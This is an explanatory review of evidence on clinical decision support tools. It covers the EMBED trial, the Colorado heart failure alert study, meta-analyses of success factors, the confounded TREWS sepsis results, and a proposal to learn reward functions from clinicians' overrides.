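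The next version of EMBED may provide a better test of design. *A Measurement Science Framework to Optimize CDS for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* reports that a group of 25 people from different roles and institutions helped choose how to measure EMBED's performance, narrowing 13 candidates to six priority categories. According to Veeva's trial registry entry *Adaptive Decision Support for Addiction Treatment*, researchers plan a randomised trial comparing an improved package with the original EMBED. Both versions are again meant to start more patients on buprenorphine.

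### Two alerts for heart failure

In *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned each of 28 primary care clinics in Colorado to one of two alerts that reminded doctors to prescribe a beta-blocker for patients whose hearts pumped weakly. A software vendor specified one alert. Clinicians and patients contributed to the other, and clinicians tested it before launch.

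| Result | Co-designed alert | Commercial alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that clinicians "adopted" | 66 of 106 (62%) | 17 of 59 (29%) |
| Alerts that led to a prescription | 15 of 106 (14%) | 0 of 59 |
| Patients who received a prescription | 15 of 61 (25%) | 0 of 26 |

The adoption figures favour the co-designed alert partly because of how adoption was defined. An alert counted as adopted if the clinician did something other than dismiss it outright, and only the commercial alert had a dismiss button. The easiest way to close the co-designed alert was to accept it, which prepared an order for the drug. Two clinicians ordered the drug by accident this way, and the pharmacy processed both prescriptions, though neither patient collected them. Trinkley and colleagues left these two orders out of the results.

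The prescribing result is stronger. If the alerts were equally effective, chance would put all 15 patients in the co-designed group only about three times in a thousand. That calculation treats patients in the same clinic as independent, which they may not be. The researchers had planned for 784 patients but stopped with 83, because an interim analysis found that the commercial alert had changed no prescriptions. Stopping a trial when the difference looks large tends to exaggerate it. The larger PROMPT-HF trial gives a more cautious estimate of what heart failure alerts can achieve. *Digital Solutions to Optimize Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Prescriptions in Heart Failure Patients* reports that 26% of patients in the alert group were taking more of the recommended types of drug after 30 days, compared with 19% under usual care.

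The two Colorado alerts had the same stated aim but different rules for choosing patients, so they differed in their exact objectives as well as their design. The commercial alert skipped some patients who were taking metoprolol tartrate, a beta-blocker without good evidence for this condition. It also skipped patients allergic to beta-agonists, which are not beta-blockers but the drugs in many asthma inhalers. A clinician would readily spot both mistakes. But the trial's prescribing rates cover only patients for whom an alert appeared, so they don't measure how much the better rules helped patients the commercial alert would have missed.

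Much of the benefit may not have required consultation. Trinkley and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the design decisions needed no local input. For example, any doctor considering a beta-blocker needs to know the patient's blood pressure and heart rate, but only the co-designed alert displayed them. A commercial developer could add both to every hospital's version without holding a workshop.

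### Features of tools that succeed

Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, examined 162 randomised trials to find which features usually matter. They counted a system as successful if it significantly improved care or patients' health on the trial's main outcome, or on at least half of the outcomes if the trial had no single main one. By that standard, 58% succeeded.

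| Feature | Odds ratio for success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians must give a reason for overriding advice | 11.23 | 1.98 to 63.72 |
| The system's developers ran the trial | 4.35 | 1.66 to 11.44 |
| Patients receive advice as well as clinicians | 2.77 | 1.07 to 7.17 |
| Advice appears inside the records or ordering system | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.80 |

If independent evaluators found success in 40% of trials, an odds ratio of 4.35 would mean that developers found it in 74%. Developers may be better at fitting their systems into clinical work, or they may be less willing to publish failures. The analysis can't separate these explanations, but both are reasons for caution about trials like EMBED and the Colorado study, whose researchers had helped create the tools they tested. EMBED's developers did, however, publish a negative main result.

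We also cannot tell from the analysis whether co-design works, because the published reports seldom gave enough information to assess usability, leadership or institutional support. The features were not assigned at random, so a hospital that requires reasons for overrides may differ from others in unrecorded ways.

Decision support that succeeds in changing what clinicians do can also harm patients. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors who received the alert abandoned the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist called instead. The alert would have looked excellent if judged only by compliance, but the investigators stopped the trial because it had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients. In the reviews from which the 162 trials came, 52 to 64% of studies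 found better care, but only 15 to 31% of those that measured patients' health found that it improved.

Later reviews are no more encouraging. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled controlled trials up to August 2019. According to a summary by SPS, a British medicines information service, the review covered 108 studies and found mostly small to moderate improvements in care.

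*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) examined use on its own. On average, clinicians used the systems in 34% of the cases where they could have, and only 12% of otherwise eligible studies reported use. Use was higher where the developers had checked the quality of the patient data and had dealt with other obstacles to the desired treatment, such as its cost. The researchers also recorded whether developers had consulted local users, but this does not appear among the predictors in their final model. This is only weak evidence against consultation, because a yes-or-no entry does not distinguish one short meeting from a year of joint work. Clinicians can also help with both predictors of use, because they know which entries in the records are unreliable and what stops them from following good advice.

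Changes that make a tool easier for staff to accept can also affect how well it helps patients. Duke, where nurses relay warnings from Sepsis Watch, had a different alert meant to predict which ward patients would deteriorate. Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, report that nurses ignored most of its warnings and that deaths did not fall, even though the score seemed accurate. The developers then designed a new score that uses colours for levels of risk and alerts staff only around 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., when shifts change. This schedule is less irritating, but a patient who deteriorates at 9 a.m. could wait 11 hours for the next alert. In the new project, researchers ask staff what affects their use of the scores and measure whether staff find the scores acceptable, appropriate and feasible. A trial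 would also need to measure how many deteriorating patients receive help in time.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts were confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine learning alert for sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians at one hospital, notes that TREWS had replaced a simpler alert based on fixed criteria there. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published results from a deployment that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality among septic patients was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when it went unconfirmed for longer. The absolute difference was 3.3 percentage points.

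TREWS flagged every patient in this comparison, so the result concerns how quickly staff responded, not whether having TREWS saved lives. Staff may respond more slowly on an overstretched ward, where patients are also more likely to die for other reasons. In the following invented example, the alert has no effect, and half of the 1,000 patients are on overstretched wards.

| | Deaths on calm wards | Deaths on overstretched wards | All deaths |
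|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 48 of 400 (12%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 88 of 600 (14.7%) |
| Late or no confirmation | 12 of 100 (12%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 72 of 400 (18.0%) |

The difference is again 3.3 points, even though confirming an alert had no effect on either type of ward. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but they could not adjust for factors missing from the records. Bias could also hide a benefit if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. A doctor who confirms an alert at once may already have suspected sepsis, much as the Epic Sepsis Model often flagged patients whom doctors were already treating.

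In *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues object that Adams and colleagues drew their conclusion without random allocation to TREWS. Adams and colleagues had themselves called for large randomised trials. Yet *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, states that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted within three hours, and treats this as evidence that such an alert can improve patients' outcomes.

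A trial in Thailand provides the more useful comparison because it randomly assigned clusters to a machine learning alert or to conventional care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, another 2025 review, reports that 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under conventional care. This is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment. The trial can't show that an alert with a different target would have sped it up less, because the conventional care group had no machine learning alert.

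Controlled studies of other AI tools also reveal little about the role of clinicians. In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) found only six studies that compared patients or users with a control group, and three of these reported meaningful improvements. In one randomised trial of 312 patients, a tool that predicted whether patients could breathe without a ventilator cut their time on one by 5.2 days. So AI advice can help patients, but only one of the studies described its users, and most did not report whether clinicians followed the advice.

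### What guidance asks of developers

Developers have little guidance on involving clinicians. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, reviewed 32 frameworks for building, testing or reporting on decision support tools. Nine had no recommendations about healthcare practitioners. The others mostly treated them as users, covering topics such as training, acceptability and who makes the final decision. Some suggested expert clinical input, but none of the reporting guidelines required it. A team could therefore follow a guideline without reporting whether any clinician had questioned the tool's target.

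No framework included a role for practitioners in preparing the data or in monitoring the tool after approval, and both are serious gaps. In the project on routine ventilator tests, for instance, clinicians warned that the recorded sedation scores were unreliable.

The advice that does exist is often vague. A British government guide requires products to be easy to use but gives no method for checking this. Evans and colleagues found one framework, DECIDE-AI, with detailed advice on testing usability. Many recommendations came from their authors' experience or from expert panels, and the government documents did not explain how theirs were developed. Experience is a reasonable starting point, but no one has tested the frameworks nearly as rigorously as developers are expected to test their tools.

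### Learning an objective from overrides

Clinicians already give developers a continuous supply of opinions by rejecting their systems' advice. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose using these overrides to learn a reward function, much as developers of language models learn one from people's choices between two answers. Suppose a system recommends r and the clinician does a′ instead. In their model,

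P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(κ)[R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])

where R is the value of an action, s is the patient's condition and c is the contract under which the clinic is paid. The clinician's capability for that kind of decision is κ, from 0 to 1. A higher κ gives a higher β, so capable clinicians' choices depend more closely on which action is better.

Singh and colleagues worry mainly about a drug that is right for the patient but that many clinicians feel unable to start. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override the recommendation for this reason, a simple system will learn that the drug is a poor choice and stop suggesting it. The researchers therefore sort overrides into five types.

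| Reason for the override | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the record | The patient has stopped taking their tablets | Its information about patients |
| Clinical disagreement | The patient's potassium is too high | The reward function |
| Lack of time or staff | The doctor will discuss the drug next week | Nothing |
| Local protocol | A cardiologist must approve the drug | Its information about the clinic |
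| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse has never started the drug | Its estimate of the clinician's capability |

This improves on treating every override as disobedience or every acceptance as agreement. They also note that a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking provides almost no information. The two accidental orders in the Colorado trial show that an acceptance may not be deliberate.

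But the method depends on the sorting, because the formula can't correct for a lack of confidence by itself. Suppose the recommended drug is better by one point. A clinician with β = 2 would override it 12% of the time, one with β = 0.5 would do so 38% of the time, and one with β = 0 would do so 50% of the time. No positive β gives the 70% in the example unless the drug is worse. In this formula, low capability makes clinicians' choices more random, whereas nervous clinicians consistently avoid the drug. The system must therefore recognise and remove overrides caused by low confidence before it learns the reward.

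Clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system has to infer the type of each one from patterns, and overrides made for different reasons can look the same. One doctor may reject a drug because the patient has just described a side effect, while another may be closing the thirtieth alert of the day without reading it. The table has no row for alert fatigue, and the closest row is for cases where the doctor agrees with the advice. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, so even a modest sorting error could fill the training data with overrides that don't reflect a judgment about the patient.

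A local habit is even harder to detect. If all the experienced doctors at a clinic avoid a useful drug because their teachers did, their overrides will be confident and consistent, just like overrides based on informed disagreement. The system would then build the habit into its reward and recommend it to new staff. The method could also introduce status bias if developers judge capability by seniority. In the main example, an experienced internist provides reliable information while a nurse practitioner two years out of training lacks confidence, but reputation and experience have been poor guides to accuracy in other settings.

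Singh and colleagues would also record what happened to each patient, which could expose a bad habit. But clinicians override advice for particular patients, so a simple comparison of outcomes would have the same weakness as the TREWS study. Their value function also includes the payment contract. They argue that contracts should reward good outcomes, so that clinicians' choices serve patients. Where contracts reward something else, the system could learn to recommend whatever pays. Singh and colleagues work for a company, Altitude, and developed the method in a deployment with outcome-based payments, so they have an interest in this approach. They say validation is under way.

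Asking clinicians for a reason would help sort the overrides, though a hurried doctor may pick whichever reason is quickest to select. Developers could interview a random sample of clinicians on the day of the override and check how often the system had inferred the right type. They could then randomly assign clinics to the original reward or the one learned from overrides, keep the screens identical, and compare hospital admissions and deaths.
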